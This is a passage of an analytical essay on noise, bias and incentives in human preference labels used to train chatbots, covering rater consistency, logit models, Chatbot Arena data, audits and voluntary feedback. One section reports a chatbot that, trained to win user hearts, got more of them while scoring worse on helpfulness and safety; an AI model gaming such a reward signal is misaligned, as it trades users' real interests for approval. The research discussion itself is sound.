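Suppose each rater chooses the longer answer about Paris with probability 0.73 and every label is an independent draw. Two labels then agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61 percent, whether they come from two people or from one person on two occasions. Suppose instead that 73 percent of raters always choose the longer answer and the rest always choose the shorter one. Two raters still agree 61 percent of the time, but each rater always repeats their own choice. We need repeated labels from the same rater to separate error from taste.

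For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point, but different people agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Much of that disagreement probably reflected real differences between people, because each person seems to have applied a fairly stable standard.

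Choices between answers look less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a test in which 10 people compared the same answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and some of the other 32 percent may have moved to "about the same" rather than switched sides, but fixed tastes can't explain this much change.

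Disagreement between raters is also weaker evidence of differing tastes than it seems. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters disagreed strongly enough to count as diverging on 24 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a public Nvidia dataset with three to five raters per pair. But if four raters each chose the worse answer 5 percent of the time, 19 percent of pairs would have at least one dissenter.

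*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that having raters label the same items twice can't reveal whether they read the instructions differently. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each could give the same labels both times.

### Clear and close comparisons

Errors should become rarer as the gap between two answers grows. The simplest way to check this is to ask raters how large the gap seems. In the three-day retest, people who had first called an answer "much better" chose the same side again in 73.9 percent of 46 comparisons, compared with 58.6 percent of 29 comparisons for "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

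The strength of preference one rater states can also predict another rater's choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test of this on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. When the stated strength was in the middle or upper range, a held-out rater favoured the same answer every time. The logit rule always predicts less than 100 percent agreement, but the paper warns against reading this result as universal agreement, and says the test doesn't show that the steps on the strength scale are equal.

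Developers already act as if slight preferences are unreliable. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team collected preference labels at four levels of strength but trained Llama 3 only on the top two, which it treated as the same.

A measure of the gap that doesn't come from the raters is better still. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care, and an AI judge scored the replies separately. The difference between the AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the direction of the human votes. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people judging persuasive arguments were more consistent when the gap was large. But an AI judge may share people's biases, so its scores are not the true values either.

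Response time might be a cheaper sign of strength. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological research in which people chose faster when they had a clear preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. In its simplest form, a person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate v, and chooses once the total is a distance a from its starting point in either direction. If the noise has variance σ² per second, the chance of choosing the better option is

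1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²)).

This is the logit rule again, with v as the value gap and 2a/σ² as the precision. Someone who waits for more evidence has a larger a, so they take longer and make fewer errors.

The same model implies that response time is a rough measure. A choice that people get right 73 percent of the time takes, on average, 92 percent as long as a choice between equal options. One that they get right 95 percent of the time still takes 60 percent as long. Differences in reading time could easily hide these gaps.

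In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared several signs of preference strength using MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four labels per pair. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to comparisons with stronger signals, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Using agreement among the four raters improved the score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Using raters' stated strength of preference improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and response time was not useful.

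Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time failed because MultiPref's raters also had to give reasons and fill in other ratings while they were being timed. Their method did benefit from response times in simulations, but they had generated those times from the value gaps. A fairer test needs timings from simple comparisons, which standard preference datasets don't yet record, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

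Small independent errors are enough to explain all of this. The evidence supports a curve that rises with the gap, but it doesn't favour the logit curve over any other rising curve.

### Which answer comes first

If two answers are equally good, raters should choose each half the time, regardless of which one is on the left. Most available measurements of this are for AI models used as judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four AI judges each compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout.

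Reversals alone don't prove a bias towards one position. A rater who chooses the better answer with probability P, whatever the order, will pick the same position in both orders with probability 2P(1 − P). That is 24 percent when P is 0.86, and it can't exceed 50 percent. Unbiased noise could therefore explain all but the top of the range, which is only slightly too high. A better test is whether one position wins more often overall. Earlier studies found that AI judges most often favour the first.

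The logit model can represent position bias with a constant b added to the log-odds of choosing the first answer. With b = 0.5, the first of two equal answers wins 62 percent of the time instead of 50. If the first answer is better by 3 log-odds units, its chance of winning rises only from 95 to 97 percent. This fits the observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that AI judges' position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

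A developer who shows the answers in random order hardly needs the extra parameter, because position then favours neither answer and adds only a little noise. With a gap of 1 and b = 0.5, the better answer would win 72.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 73.1 percent without bias.

The size of b for people is much less clear. The similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* barely changed when the order was reversed, but there is little reason for order to affect how alike two answers seem. Someone choosing between long answers might favour the one they read first or the one they remember better.

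### Mistakes on easy comparisons

With λ = 1 and a gap of 6, the logit rule predicts one error in about 400. Lapses prevent errors from becoming that rare. If a rater labels at random a fraction ε of the time, the error rate for a gap of Δ is

ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(λΔ)).

With ε = 0.1, it never falls below 5 percent, however obvious the better answer is.

Attention checks are deliberately easy comparisons. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about self-driving cars that included two. Each check paired a video of a car driving normally with a video of bad driving. In one the car crashed into a guardrail, and in the other it ran a red light. Only 146 of the 259 participants remained after these checks. Passing required a strong preference and extreme confidence as well as the right choice, so the 44 percent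 who were excluded may include people who chose correctly, and that figure is only an upper limit on the share who were careless.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. In its retest, people who had first labelled an answer "much better" failed to favour it again 26 percent of the time. If those answers were much better by the rater's own standards, that is far more errors than the logit curve predicts for a large gap.

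Ghafouri and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that people contradict themselves. They used two datasets in which people scored items from 0 to 100. People scored chatbots' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers looked for very similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency.

In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 such pairs were inconsistent, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if a minority of raters supplied most of the consistent pairs.

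The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. Three pairs had the same meaning in different words, and the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 7.9 percent of cases the rater scored it lower by more than 15 points. These reversals are the closest thing in either dataset to errors on an easy comparison.

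Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt and answer were identical each time. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real preference to report. One person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, the rater seemed to construct an opinion on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

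This classification is less informative than it seems, because it separates the first two categories mainly by content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because greetings give people little to have a preference about. People in PRISM also saw two to four answers at once, so some of the variation may reflect the other answers on the screen. The same greeting might deserve 100 next to a rude reply and 10 next to a much warmer one.

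In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that the errors are systematic and tend to be permissive.

Lapses could account for part of that lean. Random scores between 0 and 100 average 50, so if careful raters score most prompts well above 50, careless ones will seem permissive even if they have no such bias. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to be inconsistent. But random scores can't move the average of a large group from one side of 50 to the other, so some of the changed majorities must come from small groups or from raters who really have more permissive standards. If the raters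 really are more permissive, removing them suppresses a minority view, and the new majority isn't necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

They also consider the objection that a richer noise model, with parameters for each rater and item, could account for all these errors. They answer that different errors need different treatment. A random score for a greeting doesn't reflect anyone's values and should be dropped, but if someone favours an answer in 75 percent of contexts, that is a weak preference worth learning from. This is a good argument against relying on one λ, though not against lapse parameters, which do treat random labels differently from close calls. Lapse parameters can correct for raters who stop paying attention, but not for raters who pay close attention and react to the wording.

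### Similar answers and third answers

If log-odds add up, the rates at which A beats B and B beats C determine how often A beats C. Weak stochastic transitivity is a much weaker requirement, under which A must beat C at least half the time if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more than half the time each, would rule out every model that gives each option a single score.

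*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle of this kind among three small 2023 models in Chatbot Arena data. But three equally good models would form a cycle by chance in a quarter of samples, so one example among many possible trios is weak evidence. Showing that cycles are absent is just as hard. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) notes that failing to find a violation is not evidence that the requirement holds, and therefore devises a test that assumes a violation until the data rule it out. The test has so far been tried only on simulated comparisons.

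*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains that the logit rule also requires strong stochastic transitivity. In the same example, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The paper finds clear violations, but in AI models' choices rather than people's.

The best evidence about people comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. For each pair of models, it compared their direct results against each other with the results implied by how both did against other models. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for every unit of implied log-odds, almost exactly the slope of 1 that the additive rule requires. This strongly supports the rule, at least on average.

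The rule failed for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of 7,797 non-tied votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. Bakshi and colleagues excluded ties and estimated how far the log-odds exceeded the Bradley–Terry prediction for three kinds of related pair.

| Pair of models | Multiplier on log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
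| Two sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Two generations from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70 percent into 76 percent. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

Correlated errors would explain this pattern. Suppose the shocks to A and B each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. Their difference then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as ρ increases. If a voter dislikes bullet points and both answers use them, the dislike cancels out, and the voter compares the details that differ. If shocks to unrelated models are independent, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between two versions of the same model. Consistent with this, votes in the 2025 data were more decisive when two models' answers had similar wording.

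Voters also declared ties in 44 percent of votes between two versions of a model, compared with 35 percent between unrelated models. The plain logit rule does not allow for ties. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension adds one parameter for how readily people declare them. Bakshi and colleagues let this parameter vary with how closely the models were related, and this change produced most of the improvement in predicting new votes.

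A few extra parameters therefore fix most of the problem in this dataset. Plain scores left the odds between relatives about 9 percent too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. But when Bakshi and colleagues estimated the correction on the 2024 votes and applied it to the 2025 votes, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

It is also unclear whether the problem extends to reward models, which score individual answers. Arena scores average over many prompts and voters, and a mix of tastes could produce the same pattern even if every individual followed the logit rule. But two answers from the same chatbot are often very similar, so their comparison might be unusually decisive too. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs from the same system, but the effect did not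 appear in the training portion alone.

Under the logit rule, a third answer also shouldn't change the odds between the other two. Arena shows only two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges and 138,400 judgments. A near copy of answer A should take votes from A and from an unrelated answer T in proportion to their shares, but it took disproportionately more from A. The odds of T over A were about 10 percent higher than when the added answer was an unrelated one of similar strength, enough to turn an even split between T and A into 52.5 to 47.5. Within individual prompts, the shift was about 3 percent and could have been chance.

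In PRISM, the scores people gave to related answers on the same screen tended to rise and fall together. This suggests correlated shocks, but only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, clearly took votes from each other. The independence assumption looks wrong for near copies, though the resulting error in ordinary two-way comparisons seems modest.

### Differences between tasks and raters

A single λ for every rater and task implies that people are equally sensitive to a given gap in value whatever they are judging. Agreement figures seem to contradict this. When people judged persuasive arguments for *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two raters agreed 56 percent of the time, not much better than chance. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 percent on 300 sampled pairs of chatbot answers, even though raters could declare a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports still higher agreement for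 its dataset of 40,476 samples, labelled partly by specialists. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on answers' helpfulness depended heavily on quality control.

Some figures in the table are Cohen's or Fleiss' κ, which, like α, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted κ counts large disagreements more heavily, so the rows are not all comparable.

| What people judged | Measure | Agreement |
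|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | Share of matching labels | 56% |
| Chatbot answers, with ties allowed (*TaP*) | Share of matching labels | Nearly 80% |
| Dementia-care replies (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | Fleiss' κ | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness, before quality control (*HelpSteer2*) | Weighted κ | 0.465 |
| Helpfulness, after quality control (*HelpSteer2*) | Weighted κ | 0.706 |
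| Preferences in several fields (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) | Weighted κ | 0.890 |

Even between comparable rows, a difference in agreement doesn't show that λ differs, because agreement depends on λ multiplied by the value gap. The persuasive arguments may have been closer in quality than the chatbot answers. Measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. *Style Over Substance* (2023) notes that one measure of agreement between AI judges and crowdworkers fell from about 80 to about 60 percent when it included ties and inconsistent labels.

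The two HelpSteer2 rows are more useful because the answers stayed the same. After each label went through at least two human reviews and automated checks, κ rose by half. Since the value gaps can't have changed, the first labels must have contained a lot of noise, unless the reviewers were replacing honest differences of opinion with a shared standard. HelpSteer3-Preference used specialists for science, programming and languages other than English, but κ was above 0.8 in its general subset too, so its high figure isn't clear evidence that expertise helps.

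*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds a similar spread among human coders in a different task, sorting texts into categories. It covers 14 such studies, and average α was 0.61 in the seven with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

Raters evidently differ in consistency as well. Ghafouri and colleagues used demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information to try to predict which PluriHarms raters would be inconsistent, but this information explained almost none of the variation. A developer would have to measure each person's consistency directly.

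Pooling raters with different values of λ changes the shape of the overall curve. Suppose half the raters have λ = 4 and half have λ = 0.25. With a gap of 1, they choose the better answer 77 percent of the time overall. A single logit curve through that point would predict 97.5 percent for a gap of 3, but the group would choose the better answer only 84 percent of the time, because the careless half would still be right only 68 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the pooled labels might conclude that all the raters had frequent lapses.

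Giving each rater and task a separate λ would largely solve this problem. This requires several labels from each identifiable rater and some pairs labeled by more than one rater. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs.

### Errors that raters share

The standard method assumes that mistakes cancel out. Liu and colleagues describe each label as an unbiased draw from the preferences of the whole population, and compare this to a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was accurate because the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. If a misleading sign had added 100 pounds to every guess, collecting more guesses would not have removed the error.

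Even a weak shared influence greatly reduces what a large number of labels can tell us. If the errors in N labels all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand labels on the same pair are worth about ten, and a million are also worth about ten.

Length, confident prose and flattery are obvious candidates. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used an AI model to classify the reasons raters gave for their choices, looking for factors that had substantially influenced people and AI judges in earlier work. Only 5.9 percent of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4 percent mentioned factors related to sycophancy. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked. They may have worked, but raters could also learn from them which reasons were respectable. Someone who finds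 a confident answer more convincing will probably write, and may believe, that it was more accurate.

Bakshi and colleagues mention that Chatbot Arena's "style control" corrects for differences in length and formatting by adding terms for them to the logit rule. If the rest of the model is right, the length term can show roughly how much length shifts votes, but not whether the shift is a mistake, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Even a preference for length itself is an error only if raters are supposed to judge something else, such as accuracy.

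*Rater State Bias* also raises the possibility that a rater's condition changes during the work, so that labels are not noisy readings of one fixed preference. A tired rater might rely more on response length, for example. If many people label late in the day, their errors would be correlated even though they never communicate. A developer could look for this in the timestamps that often accompany labels, but without rater IDs it would be hard to tell a tired rater from a different one.

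Raters may also share a belief about the system they are training. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but the inland road is better if it will sometimes swerve. Two raters who care equally about speed and safety can choose different roads if they disagree about how well the car will drive.

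Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to see a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same time, but drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. All the driving was legal, and the order was random. After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, each group had 46 people. The researchers used only the responses given with extremely high confidence, and averaged them for each person.

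People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the usual standards. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious responses about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

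The experiment shows that a short video can move many labels in the same direction, which independent errors can't do. We can be less sure that the video worked by changing beliefs. People who had seen the crash did write less favourable comments about the car's abilities, but the crash may also have made danger more vivid, which could have made them cautious whatever they expected of the car. Because the third group lay between the other two, we can't tell whether raters normally expect too much or too little.

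A shift of this kind need not be an error, because someone who correctly expects the car to swerve should prefer the inland road. The belief changes u, the value the rater gives each clip, rather than λ, so the logit rule could still describe each group perfectly. The labels are misleading only when the belief is wrong. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour while they label. That might correct a mistaken belief that all the raters share, but estimating a separate λ for each rater would not.

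## Effort, voluntary feedback and pay for agreement

Estimating a λ for each rater treats carefulness as a fixed trait, but raters can also choose how closely to read. That choice resembles a voter's decision about whether to turn out, because close reading takes effort whichever answer is better and usually makes no difference to the rater. People who rate a chatbot's replies without pay also have to decide whether to take part at all. When pay depends on agreement, or raters want to steer the model, labelling is a game in which each rater has to anticipate the others.

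### Audits and bonuses

Suppose careful reading costs a rater c per comparison. The developer audits a fraction m of the labels and pays a bonus b for each audited label that passes. If careful labels always pass and careless ones always fail, careful reading gains the rater mb − c on average, and the logit rule gives

P(careful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(mb − c))).

The table uses a cost of 10 cents, a bonus of $1 and a λ of 10 per dollar. For the last column, careful reading finds the better answer 90 percent of the time and a careless label picks it half the time.

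| Share of labels audited | Chance of careful reading | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 61% |
| 5% | 38% | 65% |
| 20% | 73% | 79% |

With no audits, careful reading takes effort and earns the rater nothing, but the rater still does it 27 percent of the time, for the same reason that people in the turnout model vote when they have no influence. In both models, the shock could be a mistake or an unseen motive, which for the rater might be pride in the work. The rate is as sensitive to precision as turnout is, and it drops below 1 percent at λ = 50.

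The table overstates the effect of audits, because a coin flip between two answers passes half the time. If careful labels pass 90 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, careful reading raises the expected bonus by only 0.4mb. When the developer audits 20 percent of labels, labelers then read carefully 45 percent of the time, and the developer would have to audit half the labels to get back to 73 percent.

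The developer sets m, so unlike the pivot probability, it doesn't have to shrink as the numbers grow. But a developer who can afford only 1,000 audits can check 20 percent of 5,000 labels and 0.1 percent of a million. With the larger dataset, careful reading falls back to 27 percent. Raising the bonus to $200 would bring its expected value back to 20 cents per label, but a rater who dislikes risk will value that chance at less than 20 cents.

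### Checking labels that have no right answer

An audit also needs a reference to check the label against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two possible references. In its model, a rater judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin, so the lapse rate is 1 − η. A careful label is a draw from the preferences of the whole population.

The usual audit compares the rater's label with an expert's. If the population would choose A with probability p and the expert with probability q, the two labels agree with probability

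½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½).

When p and q are both 0.73, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 60.6 percent of the time, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time agrees on 58.5 percent. Telling these two raters apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction takes nearly 6,000 audits. Real datasets include clearer comparisons, but Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four they examined, even an auditor who knew every p would need 100 to 500 labels per rater. They point out that a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week would then need a few hundred checks every week, so the developer might as well have the experts do the labelling.

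Their alternative is to slip some comparisons in twice and check whether the rater gives the same label. They assume a careful rater repeats the label unless they guess, which happens with a small probability δ, so the two labels match with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2. With δ = 0.02, the always-careful rater matches 99 percent of the time and the 80-percent rater 89 percent. About 60 repeated comparisons are enough to tell the two raters apart.

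This large advantage depends on the noise coming from differences between people. If each careful rater instead chooses A with probability 0.73 every time, the developer learns no more from repetition than from an expert. In the three-day retest described earlier, people favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. That rate fits people who were always careful and had a δ of 0.64, or people with a δ of zero who were careful 36 percent of the time, and the method can't distinguish the two.

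Repetition also fails to catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, since that rule takes no thought and gives perfectly consistent labels. The calculations in *How Humans Help LLMs* use existing preference data and simulated raters who choose at random when they are careless, so they don't include raters who follow this rule.

### How raters respond to a pass mark

A common way to pay raters is to check n of their labels and give a fixed bonus if enough pass. In ordinary statistics, the chance that a good rater fails such a test falls exponentially as n grows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this chance falls much more slowly when raters know about the test, because a more accurate test lets them put in less effort and still be fairly sure of passing.

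In their simplest case, each check gives a score with mean θ, the rater's effort, and a standard deviation of 1. The rater gets the bonus if the average score exceeds a pass mark τ. A little more effort raises the chance of passing at the rate

√(n/2π) exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2),

and the rater stops where this rate, multiplied by the value of the bonus, equals the cost of a little more effort. Suppose one more unit of θ would cost as much as the bonus is worth. With 100 checks, the rater stops 0.17 above the pass mark and fails 4.8 percent of the time. With 10,000 checks, the rater stops only 0.027 above it and fails 0.33 percent of the time. Someone who had stayed 0.17 above the mark would practically never fail.

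In general, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). This rate matters to the developer because raters who dislike risk want extra pay to accept a bonus they may not get. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that under a pass mark, the developer's loss relative to observing effort directly shrinks at the same rate. If pay is proportional to the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks faster, as 1/n, and no contract can improve on that rate.

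For raters who don't mind risk, the loss can be zero however few labels the developer checks. Few people worry much about losing a 50-cent bonus, so when bonuses are small, the choice among these contracts probably matters less than whether the average bonus makes careful reading worthwhile. Both papers also assume that raters choose their effort without error, whereas logit raters would spread out around the best level instead of all stopping just above the pass mark.

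### An experiment with hidden test questions

"Golden questions" are comparisons with known answers that the developer hides among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a golden question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the other comparisons. They select the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence.

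Ninety people recruited online were asked to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were test questions. Each person could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both test questions right. For 45 people, these were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Test questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both tests right | Accuracy on the other seven, a test wrong | Gap |
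|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters. The 4-point difference between the gaps is in the right direction, but it could easily be chance with 45 people per group and seven comparisons each. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because there was no group without a bonus.

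The usefulness of very easy test questions depends on how effort affects a rater's answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that effort might change the rater's precision in the Bradley–Terry model instead of the lapse rate. The reward model gave the preferred answer to each golden question a probability above 0.9999, which means a gap of more than 9 in log-odds. A rater working at half the normal precision still gets such a question right 99 percent of the time, but their accuracy on a comparison with a gap of 1 falls from 73 to 62 percent. Golden questions therefore catch raters who click at random but rarely those who skim. Choosing the questions with a reward model also pays raters to agree with that model, even where it assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

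### Who rates replies for nothing

Clicking a thumbs-up button under a reply takes a little effort, and one click will almost certainly not change the product in a way the user notices.

Users rate very few replies when feedback is voluntary. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used an AI assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. Those ratings fell in about 120 conversations, so at most a third of the developers rated anything. At Meta, users can hold down on a reply to add a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of replies get one.

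These figures are hard to reconcile with the logit account of turnout. In its large-election formula, 1/(1 + exp(λc)), participation of 0.6 percent requires λc to be about 5, while turnout of 49 percent requires it to be close to zero. If λ per dollar is the same in both cases, pressing a button would have to cost much more than a trip to the polls. The account could fit both figures by assuming less noise in smaller decisions, but then λ would explain nothing unless something else determined how it varies.

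A likelier explanation is that most users never consider the choice. The logit rule assumes that a person weighs clicking against not clicking each time, while Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Among those who had not given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. By contrast, nearly everyone knows about an election, and campaigns spend a lot of money reminding them.

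In the survey, daily users were more likely to give a thumbs up or down, and people who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. The commenters' main motive was to contribute to AI development, which looks more like civic duty than self-interest. Only 11 percent of them said they had heard back from OpenAI, so, like voters, they seldom learned whether they had made a difference. Cooper and Zafiroglu caution that their respondents don't represent ChatGPT users in general. More than half of those who gave thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the rate in Google's logs, even allowing for the difference between occasions of use, which the survey measured, and turns.

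### What silence does to the data

Low turnout need not distort an election result, but with feedback buttons, whether users rate a reply often depends on what they thought of it. Suppose 90 percent of replies satisfy the user, and users rate 0.5 percent of the satisfying replies and 2 percent of the others. Only 69 percent of the ratings will be positive. If satisfied users were more likely to rate, the ratings would overstate satisfaction instead.

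The direction seems to vary with the channel. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73 to 76 percent of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude were positive in October and November 2024, and warns that the raters are self-selected. When Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the mood of the Google developers' messages, about 7 percent of turns were negative and 1 percent positive. The products and users differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but satisfied users may be willing to press a button even when they have little to say in a message.

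In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They treated silence as a label, counting every reply without a heart as a zero. Hearts were concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them to close a conversation warmly. In a live test, a chatbot trained with a large weight on the reward model's score received 28 percent more hearts but scored worse on helpfulness and safety than one trained without it. Over-optimising for hearts could also lead to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

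Hearts carry some information about satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But the reward model learned which replies prompt people to give a heart, and people rarely give one for a correct answer to a tax question.

### Inferring a user's care

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions, but the developer can't repeat those questions or plant golden ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

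½ + η(μ − ½).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 37 times in 50 on average, and someone who clicks at random picks it 25 times. The method estimates each user's η from a provisional guess about how attentiveness varies across the population, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates and the guess stop changing.

Attentiveness and μ are confounded here, much as precision and value were earlier. Users pick the stronger model 60 percent of the time if μ is 0.6 and everyone is fully attentive, but also if μ is 1 and everyone's attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. Fifty labels would leave a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or a quarter of the distance between 0.74 and 0.5. That is a problem for deciding whether a given user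 is attentive enough, but not for ranking users who have labelled equally often, because the ranking depends only on how often each picks the stronger model.

To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, kept the 80 percent who seemed most attentive and trained a chatbot on their labels. The table shows how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the untrained version.

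| μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped except when the two models were equally good, because the method needs a difference in quality to tell careful users from careless ones. But the simulated users either agreed with a reward model or chose at random. A real user who prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless. If the stronger model writes more, a user who always clicks on the longer answer would look attentive. Fifty comparisons is also a lot to ask of a volunteer. The Google developers gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks, and at that rate collecting 50 from each would take 16 years. People probably respond more often to a direct question than to a button under a reply, but casual users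 may never give enough labels for the method to work.

### When pay depends on agreement

With no expert and no known answer, a developer could pay two raters a bonus b whenever their labels match. Suppose that neither rater has any other reason to choose one answer, and that each chooses A with probability p. Choosing A then earns bp on average and choosing B earns b(1 − p), so the logit equilibrium satisfies

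p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λb(2p − 1))).

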